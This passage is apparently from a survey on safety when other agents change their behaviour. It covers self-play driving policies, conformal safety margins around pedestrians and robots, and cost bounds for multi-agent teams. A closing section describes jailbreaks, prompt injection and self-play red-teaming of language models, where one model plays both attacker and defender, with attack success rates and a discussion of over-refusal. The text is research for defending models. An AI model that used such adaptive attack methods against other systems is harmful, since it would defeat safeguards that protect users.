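5. Train the policy to reproduce the successful behaviour under its usual settings, alongside ordinary self-play.

Suppose the estimate peaks at 0.8 and falls to 0.2 by the time of a crash. The method then restarts from the last saved moment when the estimate was at least 0.5 and a different decision might still have helped. It found an acceptable retry for about 41% of the failures it searched, and 88% of the selected retries succeeded again.

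Wei and colleagues gave CounterPlay and several alternatives the same amount of additional training, 1% of the original. One alternative was more self-play, and another added past versions of the policy as opponents. A third adapted Cornelisse and colleagues' method, which keeps the policy close to human driving. The table shows their scores on the interactive scenes, along with scores for the earlier remedies. The last column is the average over all eight kinds of traffic.

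| Policy | Plain self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Replayed human traffic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 | 50.2 |
| Hybrid with PDM | 59.4 | 48.5 | 41.7 | 54.1 |
| Reward-conditioned self-play | 66.8 | 49.0 | 55.7 | 58.5 |
| The same, with more self-play | 65.3 | 50.9 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| The same, with past versions as opponents | 66.3 | 49.9 | 53.9 | 58.7 |
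| The same, kept close to human driving | 63.0 | 44.9 | 55.7 | 58.7 |
| The same, with CounterPlay | 73.5 | 59.7 | 63.5 | 66.6 |

CounterPlay was the only addition that helped much, mainly because the car hesitated less. It completed 45.9% of the runs in which the original policy had run out of time, compared with 4.9% for more self-play. It had a smaller effect on at-fault collisions. With normal driving settings, the original policy caused a collision in 3.75% of runs. CounterPlay lowered that to 2.57%, but more self-play lowered it further, to 2.17%. With aggressive settings, CounterPlay had the lower rate, at 1.92% compared with 3.12% for more self-play.

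Wei and colleagues take CounterPlay's larger advantage over additional self-play with replayed drivers, IDM and SMART as a sign that it copes better with unfamiliar traffic. That advantage arose partly because additional self-play lowered the car's score with replayed drivers and SMART. Compared with the original policy, CounterPlay raised the score by 7.8 points with replayed drivers and by 9.6 with the normal drivers, which are copies of the original policy. The score improved in every kind of traffic, but the gap between driving with the normal drivers and driving with IDM shrank only from 11.7 points to 10.5.

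The check in step 3 protects other cars during training. Wei and colleagues did not measure what happened to other cars once the policy was trained, and they list this as a question for further work.

### Adding a little human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues use human data to steer self-play towards human conventions. They first train a small network $\tau$ to imitate recorded drivers. Then they train the driving policy $\pi$ by self-play from scratch, with a penalty for departing from the imitator:

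$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the usual self-play objective, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is large when the policy assigns low probability to actions that are likely under the imitator. The expectation is over the policy's own observations as it drives, including situations that no human in the data encountered.

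Training with half an hour of human driving data lowered the at-fault collision rate from 2.1% to 0.7% in 10,000 new scenes with replayed drivers. More data brought no clear benefit: the rate was 0.6% with three hours and 0.8% with thirty. SMART, which learned only by imitation, had a rate of 1.6% even with all 52 days of the dataset, so the improvement is unlikely to have come only from seeing recordings similar to the test.

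The collisions were also less severe with human data. The share that changed a car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the level above which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. Given the number of at-fault collisions, these shares imply around 50 severe collisions in 10,000 scenes without human data and about one with it. This is the most direct measurement of harm in these driving studies.

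The method has drawbacks. With half an hour of data, the car left the road in 1.4% of runs, up from 0.6%, and the share of fully successful runs barely changed, at 96.8% compared with 96.7%. The average run also took 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8, so collisions may have become rarer and less severe partly because the policy drove more slowly. In the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although some replayed cars cut in so abruptly that the policy had almost no way to avoid them.

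Wei and colleagues tested a version of this method in BehaviorBench. It did not improve the score with replayed drivers and lowered the score in IDM traffic. They applied the penalty only during the final 1% of training, when the policy already had its own habits. Cornelisse and colleagues applied it from the start, which may be necessary to prevent an alien convention from forming.

### Gains that survive a change of traffic

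NOMAD is a method for adapting a driving policy to a new city without recordings of anyone driving there. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston, then continued training it with self-play on a map of Singapore. A penalty like the one above kept the new policy close to the Boston policy. The share of cars that reached their goals rose from 42% to between 87% and 94%, depending on which saved version of the policy they tested.

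These results came from traffic in which every car used the new policy, so they could have reflected habits the copies shared. To test this, the researchers repeated the training five times with different random seeds and paired the resulting policies in every combination. At each of 19 stages of training, the average success rate with a partner from another run was within 0.3 percentage points of the rate with a partner from the same run. The laser-tag players described earlier lost much of their reward after the same kind of swap.

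The agreement between runs is good evidence that the policies did not depend on chance variation in training. It is weaker evidence that they can handle unfamiliar drivers, because all five learned by the same method and stayed close to the same Boston policy. Wang and colleagues credit this shared starting point for the result. A policy with a different starting point would be harder to drive alongside.

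The policy was also tested among replayed human drivers in Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh. It reached its goal less often than in self-play, which the paper attributes to merging and yielding that depend on the other driver's response. But in all three cities it did far better than the policy it started from. This is compatible with BehaviorBench's results, because a policy can perform somewhat worse in unfamiliar traffic and still keep most of what it gained from self-play.

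In the Singapore self-play test, failures from leaving the road fell from 36.0% of runs to 0.9%, while failures involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the roads. A car that can follow a Singapore junction can do so whoever else is there, but skills that depend on other drivers are at risk when the traffic changes. When a policy trained in Singapore drove in Boston without adaptation, it kept to the left and hit an oncoming car head-on.

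### What simulation leaves open

These simulators give the policy the exact position and speed of everything nearby, but a real car must estimate these from its sensors. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-based policy to copy a reward-conditioned one, then adapted it to real images. In a photorealistic simulator, the camera-based policy completed 50% of its routes on average, slightly more than any other system in the comparison, and 33% on the hard level. Sisask and colleagues plan to add hidden objects and detection errors to their simulator before they use a policy in Tartu.

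Collision rates in simulation are also a poor guide to rates on the road. If Cornelisse and colleagues' nine-second scenes were typical of driving, an at-fault collision rate of 0.6% would mean one such collision about every 25 minutes. Some of the simulated collisions happened only because replayed cars cannot brake. BehaviorBench also leaves out traffic lights and stop signs, and its pedestrians and cyclists follow recorded paths. The next section covers statistical safety margins around pedestrians, which depend on data about how people move.

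People may also treat automated cars differently once they know how the cars behave. Suppose drivers cut in front of an automated car in 1% of encounters, and the car fails to avoid contact in 1% of those cases. That makes one contact in 10,000 encounters. If drivers learn that the car always brakes and start to cut in five times as often, contacts rise to five in 10,000, even though the policy handles each case as well as before. Cornelisse and colleagues' policy might encourage this, since it leaves larger gaps and yields more often than the one trained without human data. People could instead keep a greater distance from a car they don't trust.

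None of these studies provides field or experimental evidence on whether people change their behaviour as they learn how automated cars drive. All of them used simulated traffic, and although some of the simulated drivers react from moment to moment, none learns from one encounter to the next how the tested car behaves. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covers 56.7 million miles of driverless travel by Waymo's cars on real roads, as evidence that automated cars outperform people in some environments. The crash rate in that comparison includes the effects of any adaptation that had already taken place, but a single average cannot show whether people's behaviour was changing. To find out, researchers would have to record how often people cut in or step out in front of automated cars over the months after the cars arrive in a city, and compare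 this with how the same people treat ordinary cars.

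## Safety guarantees that assume other agents keep behaving as before

Some methods offer a safety guarantee, whereas a collision rate from a simulator only describes how a policy did in that simulator's traffic. For example, a robot can keep a distance from pedestrians that is statistically guaranteed to be enough in at least 90% of runs, or a team of robots can learn its task under a limit on the expected penalty for unsafe behaviour. Both guarantees can fail when the other agents stop behaving as they did when the designer collected the data.

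### A margin calculated from past errors

Suppose a delivery robot predicts where a pedestrian will walk and plans its path around the prediction. The prediction will be somewhat wrong, so the robot needs a safety margin. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing this margin without a model of how people walk.

The designer begins with calibration, a set of runs in which the robot makes its prediction and then records what the pedestrian did. The error in a run is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment. With $N$ errors and a risk level $\alpha$, the margin is the $k$-th smallest error, where

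$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 99 errors from earlier runs and a 10% risk level, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If the next run is like the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so no larger than the margin.

This argument requires only exchangeability, meaning that the errors are equally probable in any order. Independent runs under unchanged conditions satisfy it. The argument holds even for a poor predictor, which produces larger errors and therefore a larger margin.

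If the robot must stay 0.8 metres from the pedestrian and the margin is 0.5 metres, it plans to stay 1.3 metres from the predicted path. It then keeps the required distance whenever the prediction error is within the margin. A larger error, called a miss, does not always bring the two too close, because the pedestrian may have stepped away from the robot.

The 90% is an average over pedestrians. Suppose 5% of them run, and the margin misses every runner and about 5% of the walkers, or about 10% of all pedestrians. If a school opens nearby and runners become 30% of the pedestrians, the miss rate rises to about 34%. This happens even though nobody has reacted to the robot, because the new pedestrians are not exchangeable with the old ones.

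### How a new margin makes the old data obsolete

A robot can also break exchangeability by using the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The margin determines the robot's path, pedestrians respond to that path, and their responses determine how large the margin should have been.

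In a made-up example, pedestrians swerve more when the robot passes closer. When the robot uses a margin of $r$ metres, it needs a margin of $1.5 - 0.5r$ metres to cover 90% of the errors. It starts with a cautious 2 metres and finds from its data that 0.5 metres would have been enough. It then adopts 0.5 metres and passes closer, so the pedestrians swerve more and the margin it needs rises to 1.25 metres.

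Recalibrating after every change does not solve this, because the data always come from the previous policy. In the example, the margin goes from 0.5 to 1.25 to 0.875 metres and eventually settles at 1 metre, but every second margin before then is too small.

### Enlarging the margin before each update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate in advance how much an update could change the errors. They compare two runs in which a pedestrian has the same intentions but the robot follows the old policy in one and the new policy in the other. If the pedestrian responds gradually to the robot's position and movements, the two walking paths differ by at most $\beta$ times the change in the robot's controls. The new margin $r_{j+1}$ must therefore satisfy

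$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert,$$

where $q_j$ is the margin calculated from the latest data, $\pi_j$ is the old policy, here a fixed sequence of controls, and the double bars denote the largest change in the controls at any step.

The new policy depends on the new margin, so the unknown margin appears on both sides. The robot can search for the smallest margin that works, planning a new path for each candidate. There is also a faster method, which assumes that the controls change by at most $L$ for each unit of margin. With $\kappa = \beta L$ below 1, the smallest safe margin is

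$$r_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j \le r_j,\\[2ex] \dfrac{q_j - \kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j > r_j. \end{cases}$$

In the example, $\kappa$ is 0.5. If the current margin is 2 metres and the data suggest 0.5 metres, the formula gives a new margin of exactly 1 metre, which is what the robot then needs.

The procedure must start with a margin already known to be safe, which in practice means a very large one. After each update, the designer can be confident, say at the 95% level, that the new policy is safe in at least 90% of runs, provided the planner can find a path that keeps the required distance. This confidence applies to each update separately, so over 20 updates, the probability that all 20 policies meet the target is only guaranteed to be at least about 36%.

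The extra confidence also requires more data. The method needs at least 150 runs per update for a 10% risk level and about 1.5 million for a 0.1% risk level. With 1,000 runs at the 10% level, it uses the 939th smallest error, whereas the basic rule would use the 901st.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that passes a pedestrian. The pedestrian moves away from the car, but the predictor ignores this reaction. The required distance was 0.8, and each round had 1,000 runs. The enlarged margin shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 and met the 90% target throughout. When the car recalibrated without enlarging the margin, nearly all prediction errors exceeded the margin in the early rounds, although coverage later recovered. A margin calibrated only once stayed at about 0.54, and nearly all errors exceeded it too. These errors are less alarming than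 they look because a pedestrian who moves away tends to end up farther from the car than predicted.

In a second test, a drone flew among five others. Its margin fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and to about 1 metre after five. No test run had a collision under any of the four calibration rules compared, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute to the other drones' training in collision avoidance. The test therefore shows that the drone could safely reduce its margin, but not that enlarging the margin prevented any collisions.

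The method also has a proof that its margin stabilizes, but the proof requires $\kappa$ to be below 1/3. The drone test used $\kappa = 0.6$, so the proof does not apply to it, although the margin did settle in that test.

### How strongly pedestrians respond

The hardest quantity to find is $\beta$, the limit on how much pedestrians respond to the car. Its general formula compounds the pedestrian's sensitivity at every step, so $\beta$ grows exponentially with the length of the plan. For the simulated car, if it stays at least 0.8 from the pedestrian, the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 190 over the 50 steps. This limit would allow a 0.1 change in the car's speed to shift the pedestrian's path by up to 19, though the same change shifts the car's own path by at most 0.5. Shifting the car's path by one unit takes a speed change of at least 0.2, so $\kappa$ would be at least 38. The fast method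 requires $\kappa$ to be below 1.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating $\beta$ and $L$ by trying a range of margins and recording the steepest change between them. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real street it would mean driving close to pedestrians before knowing whether that is safe.

Some responses are too abrupt for any useful $\beta$. A pedestrian may wait for a car that approaches at 30 kilometres per hour and step out in front of one at 29. The way pedestrians respond must also stay the same from one round to the next. If people learn over several months that the car always brakes, the old value of $\beta$ may be too small.

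### Repeating the calibration until it settles

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) recalibrate the margin repeatedly instead of enlarging it to protect each update. They look for a margin that produces the same behaviour it was calculated from. At that fixed point, further recalibration changes nothing, so the ordinary conformal guarantee applies.

In each round, a margin produces a distribution of runs, and calibration on those runs produces the next margin. Suppose changing the margin by one unit shifts the distribution by at most $L_1$, and shifting the distribution by one unit changes the next margin by at most $L_2$. If $L_1 L_2 < 1$, each round brings any two starting points closer together, so the process is a contraction and converges to a single fixed point by Banach's fixed-point theorem.

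The pedestrian example is a contraction, because the distance from 1 metre halves each round. If the required margin were $2.2 - 1.2r$, the fixed point would still be 1 metre, but a robot that started at 0.9 would move to 1.12, then 0.86, then 1.17, getting farther from 1 metre each time. Moving only part of the way to each new margin can prevent this. With half steps, the distance from 1 metre would shrink to a tenth each round. Binny and Dixit also take partial steps, but larger ones of 80% or 90%.

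The tests used simulated vehicles that predict one another's paths. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used a margin, and the target was to miss at most 15% of predictions. In the three-vehicle test, all the vehicles used margins, and the target was at most 10%. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Method | Two vehicles: missed / collisions / success | Three vehicles: missed / collisions / success |
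|---|---|---|
| No margin | – / 43.0% / 57.0% | – / 35.2% / 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0.3% / 0.0% / 90.5% | 40.4% / 2.3% / 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% / 0.5% / 96.5% | 11.0% / 1.0% / 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retrained predictor | 4.1% / 1.5% / 97.0% | 7.1% / 0.0% / 97.0% |

With two vehicles, the calibration gave a margin much larger than necessary, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other until time ran out. With three, the same calibration gave a margin that was too small, and it missed four times as many predictions as it should have. A designer therefore can't assume that the old margin will at least be cautious.

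The intermediate policies had no guarantee, and some were unsafe. In the two-vehicle test without retraining, the collision rate fell from 42.5% to zero after the first calibration, rose to 6.5% after the second, and then fell to 2.5% and 0.5%. As in the pedestrian example, a margin that was too large led to one that was too small. The process also starts with no margin, so it is better suited to simulation than to real roads.

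With three vehicles and no retraining, the margins settled enough to meet the stopping rule after four rounds, but they began to change again in later rounds. Binny and Dixit conclude that the fixed point in this case is unstable. A small change between rounds is therefore weak evidence that the process has converged.

### Margins for a team of robots

A guarantee for each robot separately can be much weaker than a guarantee for the whole group. In the drone test, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculated a margin for each of the five other drones and used the largest. If that margin covers each drone in 90% of runs, and no two drones are missed in the same run, it may cover all five together in only half of the runs.

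Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this by giving each mission one score. The designer decides how many robots in each class, such as ground robots or drones, may exceed their margin during a mission. If one of five may exceed its margin, the score is the second largest of the five errors. Robots on the same mission affect one another, so 100 missions with five robots each give 100 data points, not 500.

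Changing the margin of one class can also alter the errors of another. For example, drones that keep a greater distance may give ground robots a poorer view of a target. The new margin for class $c$ must therefore satisfy

$$r_c \ge q_c + \kappa_c\,\lVert r - r_j \rVert,$$

where $r$ and $r_j$ are the new and old margins of all the classes together, and $\kappa_c$ limits how strongly the scores of class $c$ respond to a change in any of them. If no set of margins satisfies every condition, the robots return to their cautious starting values. They do these calculations by passing messages to their neighbours. If they stop early, the result may be too large but never too small.

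The method also needs less data for the same confidence. It calculates the required rank from the binomial distribution, which gives the 96th smallest score from 100 missions at a 10% risk level and 95% confidence. At these levels it needs at least 29 missions, and at a 0.1% risk level about 3,000, compared with the 150 and 1.5 million runs above. But the designer still has to know $\kappa_c$ before each update, and allowing one robot in five to fail makes sense only where a single failure is tolerable.

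### A cost limit for a whole team

A team can also learn to be safe by training under a limit on its safety cost. The usual model is a constrained Markov game, which adds a cost and a limit for each agent to the Markov game defined earlier. The agents maximise a shared reward, but the team's policy must also keep each agent $i$ within its limit $d_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C_{i,0} + \gamma\, C_{i,1} + \gamma^2 C_{i,2} + \dots\big] \le d_i.$$

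Here $C_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s cost at step $t$, which depends on the state and on what the whole team does, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later costs less weight.

Suppose two warehouse robots share a narrow aisle, and each has a limit on how often it can be there at the same time as the other. During training, one learns to enter only in the first half of each minute and the other only in the second half, so they never meet. A software update then makes the first robot enter at random times. The second robot's policy has not changed, but it now meets the first robot in the aisle and can exceed its limit. In the terms of the first section, training had made the second robot safe against a set of co-players with only one member, the first robot's old policy.

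Testing robot failures one at a time can also miss dangers that arise only when several robots fail together. If two robots approach each other and either can prevent a collision by braking, a brake fault in one does no harm, but faults in both cause a crash. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) calls such effects non-separable because the harm from several changes together differs from the sum of the harm from each alone.

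### One agent's influence on the team's cost

Zhu and colleagues study teams in which someone slightly alters what a few agents observe. Those agents keep the same policies but choose different actions because their observations are altered. To the rest of the team, these agents seem to have changed.

Their bound on the resulting increase in cost combines two quantities, one of which is the shift in behaviour. If an observation changes by at most $\epsilon$, an agent's action probabilities shift by at most $\epsilon L$ in total variation, where $L$ is now the sensitivity of the most sensitive policy. With $m$ altered agents, the team's shift is at most $m\epsilon L$.

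The other quantity is the influence of a single agent, meaning the most that changing one agent's action can change the team's expected future cost while the other actions stay fixed. This limit has to hold whatever the others are doing. In the braking example, one robot's influence is zero if the other brakes and large if it doesn't, so the larger value counts. Zhu and colleagues assume that the influence in state $s$ is at most

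$$c\left(p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $p_s$ is the highest probability that any joint action leads directly to an unsafe state, and $c$ measures how much one agent matters. Changing $m$ actions one after another can change the cost by at most $m$ times this amount. Multiplying the shift by the influence gives their first theorem, for observations altered at a single step:

$$\text{increase in cost} \le 2m^2\epsilon L\,c\left(p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

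Their second theorem covers observations that stay altered for the whole run. If the team's original cost is at most $d$, the new cost is at most

$$d + 2m^2\epsilon L\,c\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma m\epsilon L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p_{\max} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the largest value of $p_s$ in any state. The extra term appears because altered actions also lead the team into different states, where further alterations can do more damage.

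These bounds can be very loose. Suppose one agent's behaviour shifts by at most 1%, $\gamma$ is 0.99, $c$ is 1 and no state leads directly to an unsafe one. The first theorem allows an increase of about 2. The second allows about 590, even though the team's discounted total cost can never exceed 100 if its cost per step is at most 1. The second bound is useful only if the shift is much smaller or one agent has little influence.

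Zhu and colleagues infer from the factor $m^2$ that altering more agents may do more damage than altering each one more strongly, but the factor comes from their method of proof. If the agents' policies are replaced one at a time, each replacement raises the cost by at most $\epsilon L$ times the influence limit, so $m$ replacements raise it by at most $m$ times that amount. The same assumptions therefore give a bound for the first theorem that grows in proportion to the number of altered agents. With three altered agents, this bound is one-sixth of theirs.

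### Costs with one to three altered agents

In a simulated hand-manipulation task with six agents, Zhu and colleagues altered the observations of one, two or three agents. They tested teams trained with four methods that use cost limits. The table gives the average safety cost per run under random noise and under alterations designed to raise the cost even if the other agents compensate.

| Training method | No alteration | Random noise: 1 / 2 / 3 agents | Designed alteration: 1 / 2 / 3 agents |
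|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 95.8 / 107.2 / 128.8 | 106.5 / 126.4 / 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 10.7 / 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.8 / 8.4 / 8.1 | 13.2 / 18.8 / 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 37.4 / 34.5 / 46.9 | 35.3 / 43.1 / 46.8 |

For MACPO, random noise in three agents was almost as harmful as the designed alteration, so faulty sensors could be enough to double its safety cost. MAPPO-Lag had no safety cost under random noise but did under the designed alteration, so a test with random noise alone would have missed its vulnerability to an adversary.

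The costs grew more slowly than the square of the number of altered agents. For WCMASAC, the increase from the designed alteration was roughly proportional to that number, at 6.0, 11.6 and 19.1 as more agents were altered. For MACPO, the increases were 40.4, 60.3 and 63.7. In tests with WCMASAC, altering two or three agents had the greatest effect when the alteration was moderate in size rather than large.

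These figures are team totals, so they do not show how much of the added cost fell on the untouched agents. Zhu and colleagues prove that when a team is exactly at its limit and the untouched agents can still affect the cost, those agents have a response that would cancel a small increase. But a policy trained only with reliable teammates may never have learned that response. In a driving simulation, the untouched agents changed their actions more from step to step when costs were high, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as an attempt to compensate.

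They also suggest that safety training creates a weakness, because agents that coordinate to respect a limit become more predictable. All four teams in the table trained with limits, so the comparison does not show whether teams trained without them would be less vulnerable.

### What a designer must know, and what caution costs

A robot that enlarges its margin needs to know a limit on how strongly others respond to it. If that limit is uncertain, the robot can change its own policy in smaller steps. A member of a team can't control how much its teammates change their policies. To use the bound from Zhu and colleagues, the designer has to know how far the teammates' behaviour might shift and how much each teammate can affect the cost. The worst-case floors in poker require neither kind of knowledge, but a robot among people rarely has a useful floor.

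Neither approach automatically covers changes with outside causes, such as more runners arriving. The designer can allow for small ones separately. If the distribution of errors shifts by 2% in total variation, a margin that covered 90% of errors still covers at least 88%. This is the single-step version of the shift bound in the first section.

A larger margin makes a robot more cautious, and the effect is easy to measure. In the car test, the enlarged margin kept the car 1.58 from the pedestrian's predicted path, while the margin from a single calibration would have let it come within 1.34. Better data can also make a robot less cautious. In Binny and Dixit's two-vehicle test, successful trips took 6.1 seconds without a margin, 7.6 with a single calibration and 6.7 with repeated calibration.

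To guarantee that the team stays within a cost limit, the designer would have to train it to a lower limit, leaving room for the largest increase the bound allows. If the bound exceeds the original limit, as it easily can, even a team that incurred no cost in training would lack a guarantee.

Monitoring can reveal some of the changes that a guarantee doesn't cover. Conformal margins make this easier because a miss can be observed even without a collision. Suppose a designer recalibrates after six or more misses in 20 runs. If the true miss rate is still 10%, this happens about 1% of the time. If the rate has risen to 40%, as in the three-vehicle test, the designer recalibrates 87% of the time. A designer who watched only for collisions would have a 62% chance of seeing none in those 20 runs, given that test's collision rate of 2.3%.

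For teams, Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the safety cost that the agents predict with the cost they actually incur. Monitoring reward alone would not have been enough, because the designed alteration of three agents slightly raised MAPPO-Lag's average reward, from 618.7 to 626.6, while raising its cost from 0 to 21.4.

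## Language-model safety training against attackers that adapt

Unlike the pedestrians and teammates in the previous section, some people who write to language models want them to fail, and they can try again after every refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as advice on committing a crime. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from what its user asked.

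Researchers increasingly treat safety training as a game. An attacker with policy $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $x$, and the defender, which is the model in training, replies with $y$. A judge, usually another language model, gives the exchange a score $r(x,y)$, which is negative if the reply is unsafe. In the simplest version the game is zero-sum:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\; y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

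The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that lead to a reply the judge labels harmful.

### Why a fixed set of attacks is a weak test

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the defender replies unsafely to prompt $x$. A test on a fixed collection of attacks estimates the average of $f$ over that collection, but an attacker who can revise prompts looks for one where $f$ is high. A model that fails on 5 of 1,000 test prompts has a failure rate of 0.5%, yet anyone who finds one of the five can use it repeatedly. Training on prompts similar to those in the collection can lower $f$ for such prompts but leave it unchanged elsewhere. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks defeated defences that had looked strong on fixed tests.

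An attacker is much more likely to succeed if it can make several attempts. In *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker tried ten approaches to each harmful request against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Individual attempts succeeded 50.7% of the time, but at least one of the ten succeeded for 94.9% of the requests.

### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train a single model to play both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in June 2025. Each round of training has five steps:

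1. Draw a batch of seed prompts, half of them harmful requests and half harmless.
2. Have the model, as attacker, rewrite half of each kind into a harder version with the same intent. A rewritten harmless prompt should look suspicious without being harmful. The other seeds stay as they are.
3. Have the same model, as defender, answer every prompt. Each role reasons in private before it writes, and the other role never sees the reasoning.
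4. Ask a judge model, WildGuard, whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.
5. Update the shared weights with the rewards from both roles, and start the next round with the new model.

The defender is rewarded for a harmless reply and penalized for a harmful one. It is also rewarded for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and penalized for the opposite. The attacker's rewards for these outcomes are the exact reverse. Both roles get a small extra reward for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer, and the attacker gets another for preserving the seed's intent.

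Training includes harmless prompts to stop the defender from refusing everything. Suppose the reward for harmlessness and the reward for correct refusals are each worth 1 point. A perfect defender then averages 2 points per prompt, one that refuses everything averages 1, and one that fully answers everything averages 0. Refusing everything is no longer the best policy, but it still scores higher than answering everything.

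Training for the two roles pushes the same weights in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues therefore normalise the rewards for each role separately, which they found important, and penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. To keep the model generally useful, they also train it on ordinary conversations with answers written by the original model. A run uses 26,000 seeds from the public WildJailbreak dataset and takes two to four hours on four GPUs.

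They trained five models: Qwen2.5 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a version of that Llama model with its safety training removed. For comparison, they trained static defenders on the same seeds with no attacker. The table shows attack success rates on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts shared online. The last column shows the average relative improvement across eleven safety scores, calculated from the published results.

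| Base model | WildJailbreak: static / self-play | DAN: static / self-play | Average improvement from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 65.5% / 53.9% | 32.8% / 33.0% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 56.6% / 48.9% | 21.4% / 22.2% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.5% / 37.2% | 10.4% / 10.6% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.9% / 21.4% | 23.0% / 23.9% | −1% |
| Llama 3.1, safety training removed | 43.2% / 24.0% | 45.2% / 39.6% | 14% |

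Liu and colleagues report an additional safety improvement of 17.33% for the largest Qwen model. About nine of those points come from a single score, the success rate of undisguised harmful requests in one test, which fell from 0.3% to zero and so counts as a 100% improvement. For two of the other models, self-play and static training are almost equal on average. Self-play did lower the success rate on WildJailbreak for all five models, but the training seeds came from the same dataset. On DAN, it helped only the model without safety training.

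The seeds are plain requests, so the static defender apparently never trained on disguised ones. Some of self-play's advantage may also come simply from training on rewritten prompts, rather than from the attacker adapting.

The evidence that an adapting defender keeps attacks varied is stronger. Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured by how far apart they were in meaning. GPT-4o also sorted about 250 attacks from each method into 35 published categories. One category held 86.3% of the fixed-defender attacks, while no category held more than 29.8% of the self-play attacks. The self-play attacks were as varied as if they were spread evenly over 4.6 categories, compared with 1.9 for the fixed-defender attacks. These numbers are $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits of each method's distribution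 over the categories.

Much of this difference comes from avoiding a collapse. In a separate comparison, self-play made attacks only about 4% more diverse than those of the untrained base model.

### The equilibrium claim

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two policies reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. Suppose the defender always replied unsafely to some prompt. The attacker could then send that prompt every time and hold the defender to the lowest possible score, −1. The proof assumes that the judge scores refusals at zero or above, so the defender could do better by refusing everything, and the two policies would not be in equilibrium.

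Wen and colleagues point out that this guarantees safety only in expectation. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce both safe and unsafe replies. Suppose the defender averages a score of 0.2 on the prompts the attacker prefers. On another prompt, it gives a useful reply worth 0.5 nine times in ten and a harmful reply worth −1 one time in ten. Its average there is 0.35, so the attacker has no reason to use that prompt, and the defender gains nothing by improving its replies to it.

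They therefore propose a stricter standard, subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must reply as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. As long as a safe refusal is always available, the defender then replies safely to every prompt.

Neither theorem shows that training will reach such an equilibrium. It might not, because the defender practises only on prompts that the attacker writes, while the stricter standard covers every prompt anyone could write. Training also changes the weights in small steps and stops after a few hundred rounds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee convergence and that some of their added rewards lie outside the zero-sum game. Their defender's rate of harmless replies settled near 100% in training, but each of the five finished models still gave harmful replies to at least 21% of the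 WildJailbreak attacks.

Sharing one set of weights can weaken the attacker as well. As attacker, Llama 3.1 refused to rewrite 25.3% of a sample of prompts because its safety training carried over into that role. The Qwen models almost never refused.

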